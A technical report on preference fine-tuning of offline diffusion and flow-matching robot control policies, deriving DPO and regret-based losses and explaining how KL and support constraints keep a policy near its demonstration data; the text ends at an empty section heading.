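# Preference fine-tuning of generative control policies learned offline, and the constraints that keep them near their data

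## What is an offline generative control policy, and why fine-tune it on preferences?

A generative control policy is a robot controller, usually a neural network, that samples its actions from a learned probability distribution. Most current ones use diffusion, a technique best known from image generation, or the closely related flow matching. An offline policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, typically of people steering the robot, without trial and error on the robot itself. Preference fine-tuning is a second round of training. People or an automatic rule mark the better behaviour in each pair of recordings, and training shifts the policy towards the kind marked better. This shift can also lead the policy to take actions that are not in the recordings, which is hazardous on a physical robot, so most methods add a term to the training objective that keeps the policy near its data.

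The term "generative control policy" comes from Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues' *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), which uses it for diffusion and flow matching policies as well as transformers that emit actions token by token. This report is mainly about the first two.

As a running example, a robot arm has to carry a cup across a table with a post in the middle. In half of the demonstrations, the operator steered the arm past the post on the left, and in the other half on the right. Real benchmarks have similar tasks. In *Avoiding*, from the D3IL suite, a robot has to get past six obstacles to reach a finish line. According to *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025), 24 distinct paths succeed, and the dataset has four demonstrations of each, 96 in all.

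### Demonstrations, action chunks and cloning

At time step $t$, the controller reads a state $s_t$ (camera images, joint angles) and outputs an action $a_t$, such as a target position for the gripper. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

Current policies usually generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy generates the next. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains why with the example of a block that a robot can approach from the left or the right. If the policy samples each action independently, consecutive actions may belong to different routes, and the robot jitters between them. Chunks that are too long make the robot slow to react, and executing eight actions per chunk worked best on most of the paper's tasks. In the formulas below, $a$ stands for a whole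 chunk.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\theta$ the network's parameters. In words: make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

How well this works depends on which distributions $\pi_\theta$ can represent. For a long time the usual choice was a single Gaussian. Suppose half the demonstrations pass the post 10 cm to the left of the midline and half pass 10 cm to the right, and the post extends 5 cm to either side. The Gaussian that makes these data most probable has its mean at their average, 0, and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its most probable action runs straight into the post, and about 38% of its samples hit the post, although none of the demonstrations did.

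*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four simulated navigation tasks, each with 2 to 16 valid routes. Each distinct way of doing a task is called a mode. A regression policy, which outputs one deterministic answer, scored zero on all four tasks. On a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways, a regression policy averaged the two grasps and again never succeeded. Another policy in the same experiment collapsed onto one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. Because a robot needs only one good mode to succeed, success rates alone can't show whether its policy has distributional fidelity, meaning that it keeps every mode in the data.

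### How a diffusion policy learns and samples

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from actions. It samples an action by starting from noise and removing it step by step, without an explicit formula for $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

One training step goes as follows. Draw a state $s$ and its recorded chunk $a$ from the dataset. Draw a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$ and a vector $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise. Mix the two:

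$$a^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon .$$

The fixed numbers $\bar\alpha_k$ fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ grows, so $a^1$ is almost the clean chunk and $a^K$ almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the noise level and the state, and has to predict the noise that went in. The loss is its squared error, the denoising error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\,k,\,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a^k, k, s)\right\|^2 .$$

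*Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) describes this as still cloning, but with iterative denoising in place of direct regression onto the action. A bound links the denoising error to likelihood, so a small error keeps the distribution of samples close to that of the data.

To act, the sampler starts from pure noise $a^K$ and repeats one update for $k = K, \dots, 1$. In the standard form, which *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) writes out for action sequences, it is

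$$a^{k-1} = \frac{a^k - c_k\,\epsilon_\theta(a^k,k,s)}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}} + \sigma_k z,\qquad c_k = \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}} .$$

Here $\bar\alpha_k$ is the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_k$, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. Each update subtracts some of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise, and the robot executes the final result, $a^0$. The starting noise largely determines which mode a sample falls into, though the noise added later can still move it to another. Some runs therefore go left and others right, but hardly any go through the middle. Sampling takes time, so Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster 10-step sampler on the real robot, which reduced the delay to 0.1 seconds.

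### How flow matching differs

Flow matching replaces the noise schedule with a straight line. Flow time $u$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (action), and a training example is a point on the line between a noise vector $z$ and a recorded chunk $a$:

$$a^u = u\,a + (1-u)\,z .$$

The network $v_\theta$ has to predict the direction of travel, $a - z$, again with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\,u,\,z}\left\|v_\theta(a^u,u,s) - (a-z)\right\|^2 .$$

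The policy samples an action by drawing noise $z$, setting $a^0 = z$ and following the predicted direction in $N$ small steps, $a^{u+1/N} = a^u + \tfrac{1}{N}v_\theta(a^u,u,s)$. (The superscript 0 marks noise here but the finished action in diffusion, where time runs the other way.) The standard sampler adds no further randomness, so $z$ determines the action in a given state. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *VINE* that many diffusion policies can be reparameterised as velocity models of this kind, but they prefer flow matching because it typically needs fewer steps.

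The example with the post can be solved exactly. The left-hand pass is at −1 and the right-hand pass is at +1. For a sample at position $x$ at flow time $u$, the best estimate of its endpoint is $\tanh\!\left(ux/(1-u)^2\right)$, and the ideal velocity points towards that estimate. At $x = 0.3$, the estimate is 0.04 when $u = 0.1$, almost on the midline, and practically +1 when $u = 0.8$. All samples therefore drift towards the middle early on, then separate sharply to either side according to the sign of their starting noise.

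That late parting is hard for a network. An ideal sampler sends two nearly identical noise vectors to opposite sides of the post, but a smooth function must send some of the noise in between to actions in between. Datres and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that how steeply a sampler's output changes with the noise limits the number of well-separated modes to which it can give non-negligible probability. In their two easier tasks, with 2 and 4 routes, flow policies were steep enough and succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs. With 16 routes, the policies still covered all or nearly all routes, but success dropped to 47% and 41%, and about half of the noise tested between routes led to invalid paths. A cloned policy that covers every mode can therefore still produce actions that its data do not contain.

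### How often the data really have two modes

Chi and colleagues listed the ability to handle several modes among the main advantages of diffusion, and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks. Pan and colleagues dispute that this ability explains the improvement. They compared flow policies with plain regression on the same network architectures over 28 benchmarks, and found a clear advantage for flow only on a few tasks that demand high precision. When they averaged 64 sampled actions and executed the mean, success on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, fell only from 80% to 76%, though averaging should hurt if several modes mattered. They attribute flow's advantage to combining iterative refinement with noise during training. A two-step policy that used only these two techniques, and learned no distribution, roughly matched flow.

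The two groups disagree even about the same task, Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. In a state where the robot could go left or right, Chi and colleagues saw their policy choose each side about equally often. Pan and colleagues, sampling at the axis of symmetry, saw every trajectory take the same side. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in the demonstrations at between 1.0 and 1.25 for Push-T and four other standard simulation datasets, compared with 2.3 for their two-way tissue grasp at the longer horizon.

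I read this as a warning about test beds more than about the picture of the post.

When the data contain two ways of doing a task, a policy that averages them fails. Testing whether fine-tuning loses any of these ways, or modes, requires a benchmark with more than one. Counting different outcomes is not enough. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the sub-tasks in different orders, Pan and colleagues got about as much variety from deterministic policies as from flow policies, because different starting positions led to different orders. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024), which introduced D3IL, avoids this problem with a stricter measure, conditional behaviour entropy, which is high only if the policy shows many behaviours from the same start.

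Much larger systems use the same methods. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) describes one example, π0, as a pretrained vision-language backbone joined to a flow-matching component that generates the actions.

### What cloning leaves undone

Suppose a person usually sits to the left of the post, and everyone who watches the robot would rather it passed on the right. The cloning loss doesn't take this preference into account. Half of the recordings go left, so a perfectly cloned policy goes left half the time. The loss also gives clumsy demonstrations, in which the operator hesitated or scraped the post, the same weight as clean ones, so a better network would only copy the same mixture more exactly.

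More and better demonstrations would help, but they are expensive. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a numerical reward, which someone has to specify. It is easy to score whether a robot reached the far side, but harder to score whether it passed at a comfortable distance without dawdling. In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) stress that engineers have to define reward functions by hand for every task. Reinforcement learning also tends to need extensive practice on the robot, which can be slow or unsafe.

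A judge only has to compare two segments, which are stretches of consecutive states and actions, and say which is better. This gives a preference pair, with a winner $\tau^w$ and a loser $\tau^l$. Human labels are still expensive, so *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with a rule that prefers the segment with more progress along an expert demonstration. The rule has to count only the progress made within each segment, because adding up the running totals would favour segments from late in a run, whatever the robot did in them.

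To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how judgements arise. Nearly all methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each segment a hidden score $r(\tau)$ and sets

$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(r(\tau^w) - r(\tau^l)\right) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^w)}}{e^{r(\tau^w)} + e^{r(\tau^l)}} .$$

If two segments have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The model assumes that all judges share a single scale, so it fits badly if half of them prefer left and the other half right. The older approach fits $r$ to the pairs and then trains the policy on $r$ with reinforcement learning, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without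 a separate reward model.

### Why unfamiliar actions are dangerous

The preference pairs rank only the behaviour that was compared, so they provide no information about a swerve off the edge of the table if no segment contains one. Such a swerve is an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that is very unlikely in the given state under the training data.

In control, one error makes later errors more likely. An odd action takes the arm to a position that no demonstration visited, where the network has had no training and its next action is likely to be worse. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates a classic bound on this effect. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states like those in its data, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of errors in an episode of $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert could also label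 the states that the policy itself reaches, the guarantee would improve to $H\epsilon$. For an error rate of one per thousand steps and an episode of 300 steps, the two guarantees are 90 errors and 0.3 errors, up to a constant. The bound describes the worst case and assumes that the labels are optimal throughout the data.

The problem can be even worse in continuous motion, where errors can grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that action chunking has a stabilising effect that counters this growth. A popular explanation for the benefit of chunking is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to make mistakes. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests this explanation by comparing chunked policies with "delayed" policies, which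 predict the demonstrator's action from a past state but make a new decision at every step. The delayed policies perform comparably, so fewer decisions cannot be the whole reason chunking helps.

To improve on its data, however, a policy must depart from it. Some offline methods rely on a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and Koirala and Campbell (2026) point out in *VGFM* that these estimates become unreliable for actions the dataset does not cover. DPO has no critic, but it has a different problem, likelihood displacement, in which preferred and rejected actions both lose probability and other actions gain it.

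### Two divergences and a support constraint

The common remedy is to freeze a copy of the cloned policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \beta\,\text{penalty}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio of two probabilities. It depends on whose actions one averages over. Reverse KL uses those of the fine-tuned policy:

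$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Forward KL uses those of the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Forward KL is the sum of a term that depends only on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is constant during fine-tuning, and $-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$. The second term becomes the cloning loss when dataset actions replace actions sampled from the reference policy. Keeping a cloning loss during fine-tuning (a cloning anchor) therefore amounts to a forward KL penalty.

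The two behave differently in the example of the post. In this example, the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability and hits the post once in a million runs. We treat the post as outside the support, which is the region where the data have non-negligible probability mass.

| Fine-tuned policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Probability outside the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% left, 10% right | 0.37 | 0.51 | practically 0 |
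| Always left | 0.69 | infinite | 0 |
| Left and right equally, but 1% into the post | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1% |

Both divergences are smallest for the policy that hits the post once in a hundred runs, because they measure only how much probabilities have changed, not how much damage results.

A KL penalty is a divergence constraint, which pushes the policy to match the proportions of the data. Some methods impose it as a hard limit, $\mathrm{KL} \le \delta$, instead of a penalty. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) writes all divergence constraints in one form, as estimated return minus a divergence from the policy that produced the data. A support constraint only requires the policy to stay where the data have probability mass, in any proportions. The difference matters when the better behavior is rare in the data. If 95 of 100 demonstrations go left, the other five go right, and people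 prefer right, a policy that always goes right has a reverse KL of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ but a support penalty of zero, because all its actions appear in the data.

The difficulty is finding the edge of the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises probability outside the support and trains a diffusion model to estimate where the support lies, but acknowledges that this kind of penalty needs a more accurate estimate. The data for that estimate can be sparse. *Avoiding* has four demonstrations per path, so somebody has to decide how far the robot may stray from them and still count as following the path.

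## How does direct preference optimisation turn comparisons into a loss on a policy?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a simple formula for the policy that best trades reward against a reverse KL penalty. Inverting this formula gives, for a given policy, a reward for which that policy is the best. Writing the reward this way turns a loss for fitting a reward to comparisons into a loss for fitting the policy itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this loss for language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. The algebra does not depend on language, so below $s$ is the robot's state and $a$ is an action chunk.

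### The best policy for a given reward

In a single state, with a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The reward and the penalty are averages over the same actions, those of $\pi$, so they fit inside one expectation. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}\right].$$

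The denominator is positive but does not sum to 1 over the actions. Its sum is the normaliser $Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, an integral if actions are continuous, and dividing by it yields a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$ the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

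Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero if its two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, with objective value $\beta\log Z(s)$. With forward KL, the reward and the KL penalty would not combine in this way.

### How far β lets a rare mode rise

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to total one. With two routes past the post, it multiplies the odds of taking the first route by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first route's reward minus the second's.

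Suppose the reference policy passes on the left with probability 0.2, and passing on the left earns 0.2 more reward than passing on the right. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of passing on the left grow by a factor of 1.22, and the best policy goes left with probability 0.23. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of 7.39, and the probability is 0.65. Always going left would earn the full 0.2, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would incur a penalty of 0.16, for a net gain of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the best policy.

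The table repeats the calculation for rarer routes, keeping the same lead of 0.2.

| β | Factor on the odds | Left starts at 20% | Left starts at 5% | Left starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% | 6% | about one in a million |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 65% | 28% | 7 in a million |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% | 74% | 55 in a million |
| 0.01 | 485 million | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99.8% |

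A route that starts at 20% becomes as likely as the alternative when $\beta$ falls to 0.14, and one that starts at 5% does so at 0.07. A route with zero reference probability stays at zero for every $\beta$. The last column shows the danger of a small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward lead of 0.2 is enough to make an action normal behaviour even if the reference policy takes it only once in a million runs. A reward fitted to a limited number of comparisons could easily overrate such an action by that much.

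### From the reward to a loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

The normaliser is the awkward part, since it sums over every possible action chunk. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two actions in the same state share the same $Z(s)$. It cancels:

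$$P(a^w \succ a^l \mid s) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s)}\right).$$

DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. With the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, the loss is

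$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^w,a^l)}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\hat r_\theta(s,a^w) - \hat r_\theta(s,a^l)\right)\right].$$

This loss is ordinary logistic classification, with a policy's log ratio as the classifier's score. It has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy, which enters the loss only through the log ratios of the recorded actions.

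Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log ratio does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Two rewards that differ only by an amount $f(s)$, the same for all actions in a state, produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Every such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof requires that the reference policy give every action some probability. A cloned policy can meet that condition and still make a useful action so improbable that it never appears in a sample.

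The example confirms that the loss has the right minimum. Left's reward is 0.2 higher, so judges pick left in 55% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 0.2, which at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the two log ratios to differ by 2. The odds of going left are then $0.25\,e^2 = 1.85$, which gives the same probability as before, 0.65.

If judges always picked left, however, no finite lead would fit the data perfectly, and at any $\beta$ the loss would keep falling as the probability of left approached 1. The table above assumes a fixed reward, but when the reward comes from the comparisons, $\beta$ restrains the policy only to the extent that the labels conflict or training stops early.

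### What weights each pair

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\big(\hat r_\theta(s,a^l)-\hat r_\theta(s,a^w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Each update raises the log probability of the winner relative to the loser. The sigmoid in front is the weight of the pair, and it equals the probability that the current policy's implicit reward assigns to the wrong answer. (The appendix of the paper prints this weight with winner and loser exchanged; the version in its main text is correct.)

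When training starts from the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has weight 0.5. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has weight 0.05, and one that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 has weight 0.88. In the example, 55 of 100 judgements favour left and 45 favour right. At first they all have equal weight, so the majority pushes the policy to the left. As the margin in favour of left grows, the pairs that favour left lose weight and those that favour right gain it. The policy stops moving at a margin of 0.2, where 55 pairs of weight 0.45 balance 45 pairs of weight 0.55.

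Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting. The weight changes slowly when $\beta$ is small, though. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 only after the odds between winner and loser have changed by a factor of nearly 500 million. At $\beta = 1$, a factor of about 7 is enough.

### When the two options come from different states

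In Rafailov and colleagues' setting, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the normalisers cancel. Robot segments usually start in different states, and even two that start in the same state reach different ones after their first different action. Their normalisers therefore belong to different states and don't cancel.

In this example, $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy chooses evenly between two actions. In state A the arm has already cleared the post, and both actions are worth 3. In state B it is about to pass the post, and a careful action is worth 1 and a clumsy one 0. If a judge compares an action from A with the careful action from B by reward, the difference is 2, and the Bradley–Terry model gives an 88% preference for A. But the best policy keeps the reference probabilities in A, where the actions are equally good, so the log ratio there is 0. In B it shifts towards the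 careful action, whose log ratio is 0.38. The difference of log ratios is therefore −0.38, which gives only a 41% preference for A. The gap of 2.38 between the two differences is $\log Z(\text{A}) - \log Z(\text{B})$. Training on labels of this kind would raise the probability of whichever action the robot took in A.

Over several steps, one can repeat the derivation with $Q^*(s,a)$ in place of the reward. $Q^*$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the best total attainable afterwards, net of KL penalties. The maximum $\beta\log Z(s)$ then becomes $V^*(s)$, the value of the state, and the rearranged formula becomes

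$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

$A^*$ is the optimal advantage, the value of an action relative to the value of the state in which the robot takes it. If the environment is deterministic and future rewards count in full, the values cancel between neighbouring steps when one adds up a segment of $L$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{L+1}) - V^*(s_1).$$

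The summed log ratios therefore score a segment by the reward within it, plus the value of its final state, minus the value of its first state. For two complete episodes from the same start, the final values are zero and the first values cancel, so DPO with summed log ratios is exact even if people judge by total reward. It is not exact for segments cut from the middle of a run, because a judge who adds up reward leaves out the values of the first and final states. Randomness in the environment adds another discrepancy. If a cup wobbles and happens not to fall, the total reward improves, but the advantage of the action that made it wobble does not.

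### Judging by regret

A different solution is to assume that people judge by advantage in the first place. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this. They score a segment by its negated regret, which is the discounted sum of optimal advantages along it:

$$P(\tau^w\succ\tau^l) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right).$$

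The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. In the 64-step segments used in their experiments, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would give the last step about half the weight of the first.

The argument for using regret instead of total reward starts with sparse rewards. If the robot earns reward only when the cup arrives, two segments that stop short of the goal have the same total reward, even if one moves towards the goal and the other moves away. People would be unlikely to judge those segments equal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) summarises earlier evidence that a regret-based model assigns a higher probability to a dataset of human preferences than one based on total reward, and that learning with regret takes fewer labels.

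Contrastive Preference Learning rewards entropy, meaning randomness in the actions, instead of penalising distance from a cloned policy. An entropy bonus equals a reverse KL penalty towards a uniform policy, up to a constant, so $\beta$ can stand for its weight too. The optimal advantage is then $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, and substituting it gives a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w) - \sum_t\gamma^t\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\right)\right].$$

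No normaliser has to cancel here, because an advantage already has the value of its state subtracted. In the example with states A and B, a judge who compares actions by regret would favour the careful action in B 59% of the time, which matches the log ratios. Training a separate network for $A^*$ would require forcing $e^{A^*/\beta}$ to sum to 1 over all actions in every state, which is intractable in continuous spaces. A policy's probabilities already sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues also show that every policy is optimal for some reward, so the advantages that the loss fits are always consistent with some reward.

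The loss provably recovers the optimal policy if the comparisons are unlimited, the labels follow the regret model and the policy class is flexible enough. At the minimum of the loss, the fitted and true preference probabilities agree for every pair of segments. Summing that equality over all possible last actions removes the last step, because the exponentiated advantages sum to 1 on both sides. Repeating this leaves single actions, for which the fitted advantage must equal the true one. DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

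Changing the starting problem is enough to derive a version of the loss with a cloned reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) does this by restating Contrastive Preference Learning for a reward with a KL penalty. Luu and colleagues fine-tune diffusion and flow policies with the corresponding loss, which discounts the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each step and sums the results over the segment.

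The algebra is exact if judges follow the regret model, but they may not. They would need to know how well the best policy could do from each state, and to discount the future by the same $\gamma$ as the loss. Most of Hejna and colleagues' experiments cannot test whether judges do this, because the labels came from regret estimated under a trained expert policy. On a small set of human labels, the method did well on some datasets and poorly on one. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the judge of that dataset, a single person applying rules fixed in advance, did not follow the regret model.

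Some automatic judges may fit it better. If reward comes only at the end of a task, the sum of advantages within an earlier segment is $V^*(s_{L+1}) - V^*(s_1)$, under the assumptions of the identity above. Luu and colleagues' rule of net progress has the same form, with progress in place of value. The rule matches the sum of advantages only to the extent that progress measures value, so it would still give a poor score to a useful detour that is absent from the demonstrations.

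### Whole segments as samples, and step-by-step comparison

Shan and colleagues, in their FKPD method, arrive at nearly the same loss without assuming that preferences depend on regret. They condition on a segment's states and treat its actions as a single sample with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. They then maximise an unspecified score $r(\tau)$ plus an entropy bonus. The solution is $\pi^*(\tau) = e^{r(\tau)/\beta}/Z$, and $Z$ cancels in the difference between two segments' log-probabilities.

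That step works only if $Z$ is the same for both segments, which it generally is not. A distribution over actions given a sequence of states needs its own normaliser for each sequence, so two segments from different parts of the table have different normalisers. These cancel if the state sequences are identical, or if the score is a sum of advantages, which makes every normaliser 1. The score must also be a sum of per-step terms for the optimum to factor into one policy applied at each step. Taking the states as given also ignores the effect of early actions on later states. A move that brings the arm into a good position gets credit for that only if the score already includes the value of the position, as regret does. The loss is therefore sound under the regret model, as an undiscounted form of Contrastive Preference Learning, but the argument for a general score does not establish this.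 Shan and colleagues keep the policy near the data with a forward KL penalty, which they add afterwards as a separate term, and the formula for $\pi^*$ does not account for it.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) starts with two actions in the same state. It maximises $Q^*$ minus a reverse KL penalty and obtains the same log ratio as above plus $\beta\log Z(s)$. Both actions share this last term, so for a given $Q^*$ and a fixed distribution of states, this part of the derivation is exact.

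Labelling every action would take people too long, so Vatsa and colleagues extend the loss to whole trajectories. They assume that if one trajectory is better, its action at each step is likely to be better than the other's action at the same step. The loss then adds up $T$ comparisons for each pair of $T$-step trajectories. After the first step, the two robots are generally in different states, so the normalisers no longer cancel. Pairing actions by step number is also doubtful. If one arm moves more slowly, it may still be approaching the object at step twenty while the other is releasing it.

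The step-by-step loss also distributes updates differently from a loss on the summed score. Suppose the policy already favours the winner by 4 at one step and the loser by 2 at another. With the sum, the margin is 2 and both steps get weight 0.12. With separate comparisons, the weights are 0.02 and 0.88, so training pushes hardest on the second step. That helps if the policy was wrong there, but does harm if the winner made a mistake at that step in an otherwise good run. Treating each step as a separate comparison is a reasonable way to spread a coarse label over many steps, and experiments can test whether it helps, but it does not follow from the Bradley–Terry model.

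Trajectory-wise preference optimisation, a method for VLAs, keeps one comparison per pair, but the version in *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) averages the log ratios over the steps instead of summing them. Each pair contains a success and a failure under the same instruction. For trajectories of 100 steps, averaging has the same effect as summing with a $\beta$ 100 times smaller, so values of $\beta$ from the two kinds of loss are not comparable. If the winner and loser differ in length, they effectively have different values of $\beta$, and neither derivation covers that case. Xu and colleagues also object that a label on a whole trajectory doesn't show whether the reach, the grasp or the placement determined the label. This objection applies to the summed version as well.

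### The two-stage alternative

The older route fits a reward model with the same logistic loss, then runs reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty. FDPP takes this route for diffusion policies. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, both routes lead to the same policy for single-step choices. Rafailov and colleagues compared them in 22 training runs on writing positive film reviews, where they could measure the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This evidence comes from text generation, where no environment responds between one action and the next.

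In control, the second stage requires more interaction or computation. The PPO baseline in Hejna and colleagues' experiments needed 3.84 million additional steps of interaction, which would be impractical to collect on a physical robot. P-IQL, an offline alternative, avoids this interaction but must train a reward model, two value functions and a policy. When learning from images, it took 16.5 hours to train and used 9.6 million parameters, compared with 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters for Contrastive Preference Learning. However, a reward model can score behaviour that nobody has compared, so the second stage can also use unlabelled data.

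The disagreement about regret affects this route too. If people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they judge by total reward, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, and the second stage treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes this mistake. Hejna and colleagues prove that, in the entropy-regularised setting, the mistake does not change the optimal policy if the approximation has no error.

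Unlike fitting a reward model, DPO requires the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of each recorded action. A language model computes this probability as it generates text, but a diffusion policy does not, so methods for diffusion policies substitute denoising errors or similar quantities.

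## How can the loss be computed when the policy gives no likelihood?

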